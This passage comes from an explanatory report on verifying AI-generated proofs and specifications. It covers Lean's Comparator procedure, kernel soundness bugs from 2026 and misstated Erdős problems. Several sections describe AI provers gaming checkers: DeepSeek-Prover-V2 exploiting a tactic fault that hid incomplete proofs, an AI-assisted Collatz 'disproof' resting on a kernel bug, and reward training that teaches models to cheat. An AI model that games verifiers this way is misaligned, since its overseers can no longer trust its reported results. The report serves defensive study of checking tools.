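|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 189 in VERINA | Random testing and an AI prover | 12 (6%) |
| Feng and colleagues | 161 in CLEVER | Random testing | 16 (10%) |
| Amaral and colleagues | Those in 24 Dafny files | Program mutation | 5 files (21%) |

People had curated both sets of reference contracts. In the Dafny sample, language models had written four of the five programs with weak contracts, including the common-elements program. The researchers who generated these four had inspected them by hand but reported only one of the weaknesses.

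Newer systems that test contracts while writing them seem to do better. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports no weak contracts among the 108 problems its system solved, which include the same four tasks. *SpecSyn* (2026) uses mutation for a similar purpose. Its system creates variants of a program that behave differently and strengthens the contract to distinguish them.

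Feng and colleagues also had a language model write contracts for 188 of the VERINA problems. They judged five to be wrong or needlessly strict, and describe the faults as requiring too much rather than too little. Two of the five added requirements that the problem didn't state, such as how to break a tie, because the system favours contracts with a single right answer. Like a false theorem statement, a contract that requires too much can waste effort, but it does not allow a program that does too little to pass.

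The tests were much less effective on these contracts than on the benchmarks. Testing caught only two of the seven faulty contracts that a language-model reviewer had passed. In three of the other five, the model's own test cases happened to satisfy the mistaken rule, so they could not reveal it. Test cases from an independent source might have revealed it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report results that look far worse in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They asked six models to write contracts in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, for 164 short programming problems. A contract passed if a model could prove that the contract accepted every correct output in a large test set, but could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1%.

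These scores don't mean that 72% or 99% of the contracts were faulty, because a proof attempt can fail even when the contract is sound. When Yang and colleagues tested 164 contracts that experts had written and reviewed, the best model could prove for only 50 of them (30%) that the contract accepted all the correct outputs. Most of the other attempts must have failed because the proofs were difficult. The expert contracts took several person-weeks to write, which suggests roughly one or two hours each.

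Testing can also probe assumptions about the environment. Goldweber and colleagues wrote small proofs about particular cases of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in a blockchain network agree even if some are malicious. One proof was supposed to show that a malicious computer could copy a signature from one message into another, as a real attacker could. The proof failed because the specification allowed this only for certain types of message. When the researchers removed the restriction, the safety proof for the whole system also failed.

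The same specification had two other faults that made it too weak. One let attackers use honest computers' signatures without having received them. The overly strict rule had hidden the effect of these two faults, so the full proof had succeeded despite all three. Writing a complete set of such tests took from a few hours for a simple system to several days for a large one.

### Bugs in systems that already had proofs

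Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers at once. They read the code, tested it, and fed it faulty network and disk behaviour. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The other 11 were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

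Many of the shim bugs broke an assumption the proof relied on. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One lost message could stop a server from ever seeing an update. Verdi, another of the three systems, deleted its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang.

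Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, despite searching for them specifically. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four similar unverified systems. The unverified systems were larger and had many more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the proofs were preventing real errors. The researchers then built tests aimed at the boundaries of verified code, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

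Random testing of CompCert, a verified C compiler, produced a similar pattern. According to Fonseca and colleagues, a 2011 study used a tool called Csmith to generate C programs and found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert. Goldweber and colleagues attribute two CompCert bugs to specifications that demanded too little. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the study found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages but did find some in the unverified part that reads the source code.

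The same blog post describes an April 2026 experiment on lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then asked a Claude agent to attack the rest. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many malformed inputs. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105.8 million times.

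They found two bugs, both in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends. It miscalculated the memory needed for an extremely large array, reserving about 23 bytes and then allowing the program to write far more. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which used the file size stated in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

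The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified compression code. This is good evidence about crashes and memory safety, which the tools checked for, but weaker evidence about whether the compressed data was correct, since a program can produce a wrong answer without crashing.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Lean-zip's main theorem, which Lean (2026) publishes on its website, states that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the caller allows enough room for the output. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. Lean-zip does compress, and it passed zlib's test suite, but the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or to follow a format that other programs can read.

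Mutation can reveal a missing requirement only if the program happens to meet it. If IronFleet's programmers had forgotten about duplicate requests in both the code and the contract, there would have been nothing to disable. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that mutation may report nothing if the program is as faulty as its contract. Tests on known answers fail similarly when their author has overlooked the same requirement.

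Contracts also tend to leave out time and memory. One of Verdi's crashes came from code that Coq had generated from a verified function, whose proof didn't cover memory use. The function used more and more memory as it worked through a list of missing requests, and it crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Yang and colleagues deliberately exclude time and memory from their contracts, which describe only the relation between input and output.

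Fonseca and colleagues recommend that someone other than the specification's author write its tests. They also suggest combining the specification with that of an application that depends on it. They did this with IronFleet and a simple counter, and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value. Users expect one request to count once, so the proof made the missing requirement obvious without any change to IronFleet's code.

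## Confirming that the proof checker was not fooled

Even when a statement or contract is exactly right, a solver can get a false proof accepted by fooling the program that checks it. Lean handles a proof in two stages. The elaborator translates what the author wrote into a fully explicit formula and proof, running tactics (small programs that build proof steps). The kernel then checks the result. Anyone who relies on the outcome trusts Lean's logic, the kernel, and all the software that determines which formula reaches the kernel and what message appears on the screen.

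Lean also lets users write their own notation, tactics and commands, and the elaborator runs that code while it reads the file. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a blog post by Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas, a Lean programmer, describes how such code can change what the word `theorem` does, replace the parser, or overwrite Lean's own files on disk. The same process runs this code and then produces the "no errors" message, so an untrusted file can tamper with the message as well as the proof.

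The two blue ticks that Lean's editor shows beside a proved theorem can mislead honest authors too, because they appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is only `sorry`. According to the Lean Language Reference, the ticks are enough for everyday work. It sets out stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

### The procedure

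The strictest of these uses Comparator, a tool maintained by the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used it to judge AI attempts at open problems, and they list the kinds of cheating it blocks. Together with the documentation in Lean's *Comparator*, their account gives this procedure:

1. Fix the statement. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. They must do this before compiling anything from the solver, because code in the submission could rewrite the challenge.
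2. Compile in isolation. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox that limits which files it can change. Adamczewski and Bloom also kept the model and Comparator in separate containers without network access, and passed only Lean source code between them. A model that altered its own copy of Lean or Mathlib gained nothing, because Comparator had a clean copy.
3. Compare statements and definitions. Comparator exports both files to a plain data format. It checks that the submitted theorem is identical to the one in the challenge, and so is every definition it depends on. This stops a solver from proving a similar but easier theorem, or from redefining "prime", say, to make the original trivial.
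4. List the axioms. Comparator rejects a proof that uses any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. This rules out `sorry`, which Lean treats as an axiom, and any claim the solver has simply declared. It also rules out `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code and so requires trust in Lean's compiler.
5. Replay the proof. A submission can switch off kernel checking while it compiles, or insert a theorem without it. Comparator disregards that compilation and sends the exported proof through the kernel again.
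6. Run a second kernel. Comparator can also pass the proof to nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the language Rust.

Comparator cannot determine whether a solution is the intended one when the challenge leaves part of the statement for the solver to fill in. Suppose the solver must define a proposition and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The author wants the answer "true" or "false", but the solver can define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence immediate. Comparator accepts this, so Lean's guidance is to check every such definition another way, possibly with a human reader.

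Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the problem by asking only for a proof or disproof of a fixed statement. One of their questions was how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so they turned the question into three conjectures, one for each value.

### Set-up and machine time

These steps need no reviewer once the challenge file exists. Comparator runs on Linux and needs two supporting programs, one for the sandbox and one for the export, plus nanoda if the user wants a second kernel. A configuration file tells it what to check:

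```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["my_theorem"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

A person who knows Lean and Linux could probably install all this in a few hours. Each new problem then needs only a challenge file and a few lines of configuration. Updates add some recurring work, because the exporter has to match the project's version of Lean. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) discusses a site that runs several Lean kernels on the same tests and reports that one kernel stopped handling some tests after a version change.

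Rechecking all of Mathlib gives a rough upper limit for machine time, since few submissions are anywhere near as large. On Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* page, an independent kernel does this in about 37 minutes, using 6.3 GB of memory. A participant in Breitner's discussion said nanoda was almost twice as fast as Lean's own kernel on the same library. If Lean's kernel is also about half as fast as kiota, running both over Mathlib would take just under two hours. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model 72 hours and $300 per problem, so even this would add less than 3% to that time.

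Ordinary submissions should take much less. Axiom's *comparator*, the documentation for a hosted version of the tool, gives an example with a limit of 120 seconds and about 4 GB. The computation required still matters to people who check very large numbers of proofs. Axiom also offers a faster check, *verify_proof*, which trusts the Lean environment "in the interest of scalability", and it refers users with untrusted code to slower, isolated tools.

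Strict rules also reject some proofs that may be valid. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) inspected the axioms behind 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems. All 438 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used only the three standard axioms. Of the 197 from another model, Kimina-Prover-72B, 11 relied on `native_decide`. If those 11 are valid, the axiom rule wrongly rejects about 6% of Kimina's proofs and none of DeepSeek's. A solver that knows the rule in advance can usually prove the claim another way, though the proof may take longer to find. A second kernel can also neither accept nor reject a proof. The one that rechecked Mathlib did neither after running for seven minutes on a test named for the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

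### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to exploit a fault in Lean's elaborator. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a result that completes the current step. If it finds none, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the author can carry on, and Lean normally displays a warning. In versions before 4.20.0, a particular kind of type error in the same proof could stop Lean before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel for checking, and Lean then reported no error.

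Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs benefited, one for a miniF2F problem and two for problems in PutnamBench, a set drawn from a university mathematics competition. DeepSeek had used Lean 4.9, which was then about ten months old.

Readers found the problem quickly. Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, opened an online discussion of the model's record PutnamBench score on 30 April 2025. The next morning, Wang Jingting pointed out that two proofs printed in the paper used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Auguste Poiroux then ran all the published miniF2F proofs through Lean 4.9 and reported no issues. Five minutes later, someone pointed to an incomplete proof among them. Poiroux's script had missed it because it relied on Lean's warnings, and the fault suppressed the warning. A better automatic check would also have found the incomplete proof.

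Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, worked out which checks would have exposed the fault. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have done so, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Replaying the file through the kernel would not have been enough by itself, because the kernel would have checked only what was in the file, and the bad theorem wasn't there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator does not address this fault. That seems to conflict with Rute's explanation, because Comparator looks for the named theorem in the export and should reject a submission that lacks it.

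Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu found no bad proofs among DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs, which is also puzzling because one of them was bad. DeepSeek may have removed or replaced it before their audit. One bad proof in roughly 440 is about 0.2%, far below the roughly one fifth that Ospanov and colleagues traced to excessively simplified statements. On this benchmark, then, faulty statements let through far more unintended solutions than the faulty tactic did.

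### Kernel bugs in 2026

The DeepSeek fault did not affect the kernel. A soundness bug is more serious, because it lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. In December 2025, Rute still said that AI systems rarely exploited Lean's quirks. The following summer, people using AI found a series of soundness bugs.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps the two apart, so it was not vulnerable.

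Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a kernel bug that Comparator could not guard against.

According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, when the kernel processed certain definitions of data types nested inside other types, it dropped some of their arguments without checking them. Lean's elaborator does check those arguments, so the proof had to pass the definition directly to the kernel. Comparator's replay used the same faulty kernel and gave the same wrong answer.

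Kumar published the disproof on 25 July. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The false result seems to have misled few people, if any. Max describes it as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, and writes that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat.

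The developers then examined the kernel more closely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, released on 10 August. Five fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Comparator was exposed to two of the five: the Collatz bug and one in how the kernel recognised the type of propositions.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the three soundness faults listed in the release notes for Lean 4.34.0. That version came out on 14 September, but the fixes were already available in a patch released on 21 August (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.1*, 2026). In the first fault, the kernel's result when checking whether two expressions were equal could depend on which checks it had run before. In the second, the kernel skipped a safeguard when it couldn't determine whether an expression was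 a proposition. The third was in Lean's runtime, where a memory-management counter could overflow and corrupt data on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

That makes eight confirmed soundness faults fixed between 22 July and 21 August. Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its ticks beside a bogus proof because of a fault in a text-handling function.

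According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### How far a second checker helps

A second kernel helps if its faults differ from the first one's. Five of the eight faults affected, or appear to have affected, people who used Comparator with Lean's kernel alone. The release notes indicate how nanoda would have done on each:

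| Fault | Fix released | Would nanoda have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types (Collatz) | 28 July | Yes, if up to date |
| Unrecognised type of propositions | 10 August | Yes |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier ones | 21 August | Yes |
| Safeguard skipped for unclear expressions | 21 August | No |
| Overflowing memory counter | 21 August | Yes |

Nanoda would thus have stopped four of the five, but 80% is a poor estimate of how often it would catch a determined solver. Testers were looking for faults in Lean's kernel, and most had no reason to get past nanoda as well. Kumar's disproof did get past both. The copy of nanoda that accepted it was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never examined, and it placed that expression exactly where the old nanoda would let it through.

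To fool two kernels, a solver needs two usable bugs at once, which is harder than needing one. But a solver can search for an input on which both kernels fail, so we can't treat their failures as independent and multiply two failure rates of, say, one in a thousand to get one in a million. Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Anyone relying on two kernels therefore needs to keep both up to date, as the Lean Language Reference advised when the fix came out.

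One bogus proof could exploit the fault that nanoda missed and fool both kernels, because they made the same kind of mistake. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, did not make that mistake. But lean4lean had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of those data types was copied from the official kernel. It is also written in Lean, so a fault in Lean's runtime could affect it, whereas the overflowing counter did not affect nanoda.

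According to the developers, current versions of nanoda and lean4lean would together have stopped all five faults. Comparator runs only nanoda automatically, so a user has to run lean4lean separately, which takes more machine time and adds another program to maintain.

Another approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes work towards this for lean4lean, and that work uncovered a soundness bug. But Thomas notes that nested data types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the last parts not yet formalised.

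### Quick repairs and repeated discoveries

Lean's developers repair these bugs fast and have also made it harder for new ones to cause damage. The Lean Language Reference describes several additional checks in version 4.34.0. One makes the kernel verify the rules it generates for new data types, which it previously accepted without checking. An error in generating those rules should now lead to a rejection instead of a false proof.

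The run of discoveries could mean that testers are using up a limited stock of bugs, or that stronger models can find bugs that were out of reach before. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, suggested that the Lean and nanoda bugs surfaced so close together because strong models are now available. Both explanations can be true, and we cannot tell from a few months of release notes how many bugs remain.

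Max and Thomas both expect more bugs. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max thinks one will, because developers train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and such training often teaches models to cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found some of their bugs while cheating in training or found all of them in deliberate tests.

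Thomas agrees that models will cheat but thinks people will catch them within the 48 hours. An exploit usually has to call unusual parts of Lean, which a text search can find, and investigators can safely examine the exported proof because it contains no code to run. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source immediately produces an error. Thomas worries more about an exploit buried in an enormous proof, since a model can produce millions of lines. His argument also depends on experts choosing to look. They will for a famous conjecture, but few people would spend an afternoon on one of ten thousand routine proofs.

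A fix in Lean doesn't reach people who stay on an old version. DeepSeek used an old version for its benchmark, and Axiom's documentation for its hosted Comparator lists support only for Lean 4.21.0, which predates all the fixes of 2026. Developers have good reason to keep old versions, since an update can break existing proofs. After updating, they can recheck their stored proofs with the corrected kernels, which takes minutes or hours of machine time. If a proof fails, someone has to find out whether it relied on a bug or only needs changes to work with the new version.

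## Comparing what was proved with what was meant

Once a checker has accepted a proof, someone still has to compare the result with the original question. This reader has an advantage over anyone who audited the statement beforehand, because the finished proof's length and the assumptions it uses give clues about the statement. Many of the documented cases involve the more than a thousand problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on erdosproblems.com, and AI developers often test their systems on those still marked open.

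### Proofs that are too easy

A program that settles a decades-old problem in a few lines may have settled a different problem from the one intended. Erdős problem 728, which *Formal Conjectures* lists among its corrected statements, is a simple example. The uncorrected statement required, for any positive ε and C, whole numbers a, b and n such that a and b are both larger than εn, a + b is larger than n + C log n, and a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. If ε is below 1, you can set b = n. Then a + b − n equals a, so the two products are equal, and any large enough a meets the remaining conditions. The source had left out an upper bound keeping a + b close to n, which would have ruled out this shortcut for large n.

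In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris Alexeev describes a similar surprise with problem 56. Two mathematicians had disproved the conjecture in 1994 with a counterexample in which one parameter was 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their argument with Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, Aristotle found a counterexample with parameters as small as 2. The conjecture omitted a hypothesis that readers were expected to supply. In problem 480, Aristotle's counterexample exploited a typo in the Lean statement, which had m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

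In November 2025, Nguyễn opened an online discussion of another Aristotle proof (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that the proof was very short and argued that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. He cited a theorem of logic showing that some provable statements have only extremely long proofs. James Hanson objected that the statements behind this theorem are artificial. No theorem shows that interesting problems must have long proofs, and nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's last theorem. Hanson still thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written this problem down incorrectly.

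A proof can also be easy when the formal statement matches the intended problem. Bloom pointed out that a problem may stay open for 30 years because nobody has seriously tried it, and he had not tried this one himself. So a short proof is a good reason to reread the statement, but automatically rejecting short proofs would discard genuine solutions to neglected problems.

### Erdős problem 124

The proof under discussion was of problem 124. Alexeev had started Aristotle on several open problems on a Friday night and woke to an email saying that it had resolved one.

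The problem starts with a finite set D of whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The set {3, 4, 7} qualifies because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For each d in the set, choose some distinct powers of d, then add up everything you have chosen. Can you reach every sufficiently large whole number this way? Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives two versions of the question in Lean, slightly simplified here:

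```lean
-- Erdős, 1997
∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) →
  1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, (d - 1 : ℚ)⁻¹ →
  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0

-- Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, 1996
∀ k ≠ 0, ∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) →
  1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, (d - 1 : ℚ)⁻¹ → D.gcd id = 1 →
  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d k
```

The phrase `∀ᶠ n in atTop` means "for all sufficiently large n". The number after `sumsOfDistinctPowers d` is the lowest exponent allowed. It is 0 in the 1997 version, so every d can contribute d⁰ = 1, but at least 1 in the 1996 version, which rules out that contribution. The 1996 version also requires the members of D to have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

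The proof takes a paragraph when the ones (the powers d⁰) are available. We list all the powers of all the members of D in increasing order and let a be the next power to be added. If the powers of d already listed are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹, they add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). Since dᵐ is not yet on the list, it is at least a, so this sum is at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total S over all d in D is at least a − 1, which means a is at most S + 1. If the earlier powers can make every number from 0 to S, including a extends the range to S + a without leaving a gap. Repeating this step reaches every whole number. Without the ones, the sums are too small and the argument fails.

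Accounts of the case differ on what was wrong with the statement, partly because both the Lean version and Erdős's text had a fault. The Lean statement that Aristotle received included an unintended extra hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof did not rely on it, so the result holds without it. Anyone can test this by deleting the hypothesis and rechecking the proof.

The fault in Erdős's text did matter, because Aristotle proved the easier version of the problem, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one. Bloom explained in the discussion that Erdős and three co-authors had posed the harder version in 1996, and that Erdős alone had posed the easier one in two problem collections in 1997. A change to the conclusion made the problem easy by allowing sums that include ones, although Alexeev describes Erdős as having altered the hypotheses.

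Whether this counts as an unintended solution depends on what Erdős had in mind, which nobody knows. Alexeev thinks he probably meant something else. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have been thinking of the harder problem and misstated it, but called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

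The readers worked quickly. The discussion had been open for 41 minutes when Buzzard asked for someone to check the statement, and for about three hours when Bloom's explanation appeared. But the result was widely publicised, and the person who runs the problem database was taking part. A reader who compared the Lean statement only with the 1997 text could have found the extra hypothesis but not the more important discrepancy, which shows up only in the 1996 paper.

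### The Aletheia study

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) counted how often correct proofs answered the wrong question. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then marked as open. Aletheia writes and checks proofs in ordinary language, and its built-in verifier discards answers that seem wrong.

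| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Since these were natural-language proofs, the figure measures how often the system solved a misread or misstated problem, not how often a Lean proof of the wrong statement gets past a proof checker. A checker might have rejected the 137 fundamentally flawed answers, but it would have accepted a correct formal proof of any of the 50 misread or misstated problems.

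The base rate of unintended answers is high partly because the intended problems were hard. Aletheia solved only 13 of the 700 as intended, while many of the misread versions were trivial. A stronger solver would solve more problems as intended, so this rate would fall even if the solver misread problems just as often.

Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms. The website defines its conventions, but the researchers had not given these definitions to Aletheia, so it could confuse two valid meanings of "convolution" or "complete". Supplying them would be an easy way to prevent many of these errors. Writing the problem in Lean would also force someone to choose a meaning, though that person could choose wrongly. The remaining cases came from copying errors or omissions, either on the website or in Erdős's papers.

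People read the answers in two rounds. In the first, mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant fields quickly narrowed the answers to 27 candidates, accepting that some of their judgements might be wrong. Specialists then examined those 27 carefully and consulted outside experts. Since 63 answers were technically correct, the first round must have removed at least 36 of them, which suggests that most of the misreadings were easy to spot.

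The last step was the longest and most arduous. The researchers checked whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. They don't report the hours, but they say the literature search was the hardest part for the experts. During this step the count fell from a substantially higher number to 13, and the count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. For example, a passing remark in a 1981 paper turned out to answer Problem 1089, though its authors seemed not to realise that they had solved an Erdős problem.

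A reviewer who cares only about intent could skip part of this search, because a proof can solve the intended problem without being new. But checking intent and checking novelty are hard to separate completely, because old papers also show what a problem originally said, as they did for problem 124.

### Erdős problem 75

One of Aletheia's correct answers failed only at the last step, and little in its proof suggested that it would. Problem 75 concerns the chromatic number of an infinite graph, which is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points, or vertices, so that no two joined vertices share a colour. The problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite pieces are very loosely connected. For every ε > 0, any piece with n vertices must contain more than n¹⁻ᵋ vertices with no two joined, provided n is large enough.

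Aletheia started from a theorem, published by Chris Lambie-Hanson in 2020, that provides graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which only enormous finite pieces need many colours. Aletheia used a graph in which any piece that needs k colours, for k at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) vertices. A piece with n vertices therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Vertices of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour gives a set of at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) vertices with no edges between them. This is more than n¹⁻ᵋ once n is large, because log₂ log₂ n grows more slowly than any power of n.

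The proof is short, but it correctly solves a non-trivial problem and relies on a recent research theorem, so it doesn't look like a trick. Feng, Trinh and colleagues contrast it with problem 124, whose solution was so simple that the flaw was easier to notice. They learned only after consulting outside experts that problem 75 as listed was not the intended one. The website had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem. He stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with two co-authors and in another 1995 paper.

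The missing condition limits the size of the graph. Feng, Trinh and colleagues correct a stronger form of the question, which asks for a fixed fraction of the n vertices to be unjoined, by requiring the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices as well as chromatic number ℵ₁. Another of Google's internal models had solved the stronger form as misstated, using a graph with 2^ℵ₁ vertices. This is more than ℵ₁, so the missing condition would have ruled out that graph.

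That solution contained an invalid step, which the researchers repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove. They then found essentially the same argument in the 1982 paper, and struggled to tell from the model's logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it. The work of assessing the solution was wasted because the question was wrong.

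### Results that matched the question

Other reviews found far fewer errors. AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write Lean proofs with help from AlphaProof. It attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which another AI agent had translated into Lean, and resolved 44. Adamczewski (2026) reports in *OEIS Open* that people reviewed all 44 statements and found no misformalisation.

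The conjectures were well suited to translation because most of them involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. The sample is also small. Even if reviewers never miss an error, finding none in 44 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% at the 95% confidence level.

Adamczewski then ran general-purpose language models on the same 492 statements without reviewing them further. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. He thinks at least some of the 492 are probably misformalised, and that these are likely to be easier to resolve. He rechecked the accepted proofs with Comparator, which rejected the proofs for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. His average cost per resolved conjecture was $6 to $10, depending on the model, so even a short expert review could cost more than finding the proof.

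AlphaProof Nexus also tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in *Formal Conjectures* and resolved nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, those nine statements came from seven problems, of which four were unambiguously settled. Problem 741 is now marked as solved, but the answer depends on the definition of "density", and the problem is still open under one reading. The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and for problem 138 it settled only a variant that Erdős had also posed. None of these Lean statements was faulty, but the number of accepted statements is more than twice the number of problems that were clearly solved.

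Bloom reviewed the statements in FrontierMath Erdős. He and Adamczewski took the Lean statements for 50 of its 68 conjectures from *Formal Conjectures*. Where several versions existed, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. Software translated the other 18 conjectures, and Bloom checked each translation against the original. If the original could be read in several ways, he picked the reading closest to the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

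GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, resolved two of the 68 within the benchmark's budget and three more in additional attempts. Bloom read all five proofs and wrote informal explanations, and the paper presents them as answers to the problems Erdős posed. This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. Most of the problems had decades of research behind them, which helps establish what they mean, and Bloom was the curator of the database.

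A famous problem may also have an official statement to compare the proof with. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for determining whether their solutions can break down. The official problem description lists four alternatives, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. In A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid, while in C and D, solutions can break down under a smooth outside force.

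In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI used the library's existing Lean statement and changed only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. A reader can therefore compare two short files to confirm that OpenAI did not alter the question, then compare the library's version with the Clay text. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) also classes the result as resolving the forced C and D formulation.

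The library played the same role for two other recent results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. In both cases people wrote formal proofs of statements already in the library, so nobody could have adapted the wording to suit the solution. The maintainers also check by hand any result on a conjecture still listed as open, in case the proof settles a misformalised version.

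### Refereeing proofs in ordinary language

Without a formal proof, readers have to check the argument as well as the question. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose authors have solved them but not yet published the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. The organisers recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem, and assigned two or three to each solution.

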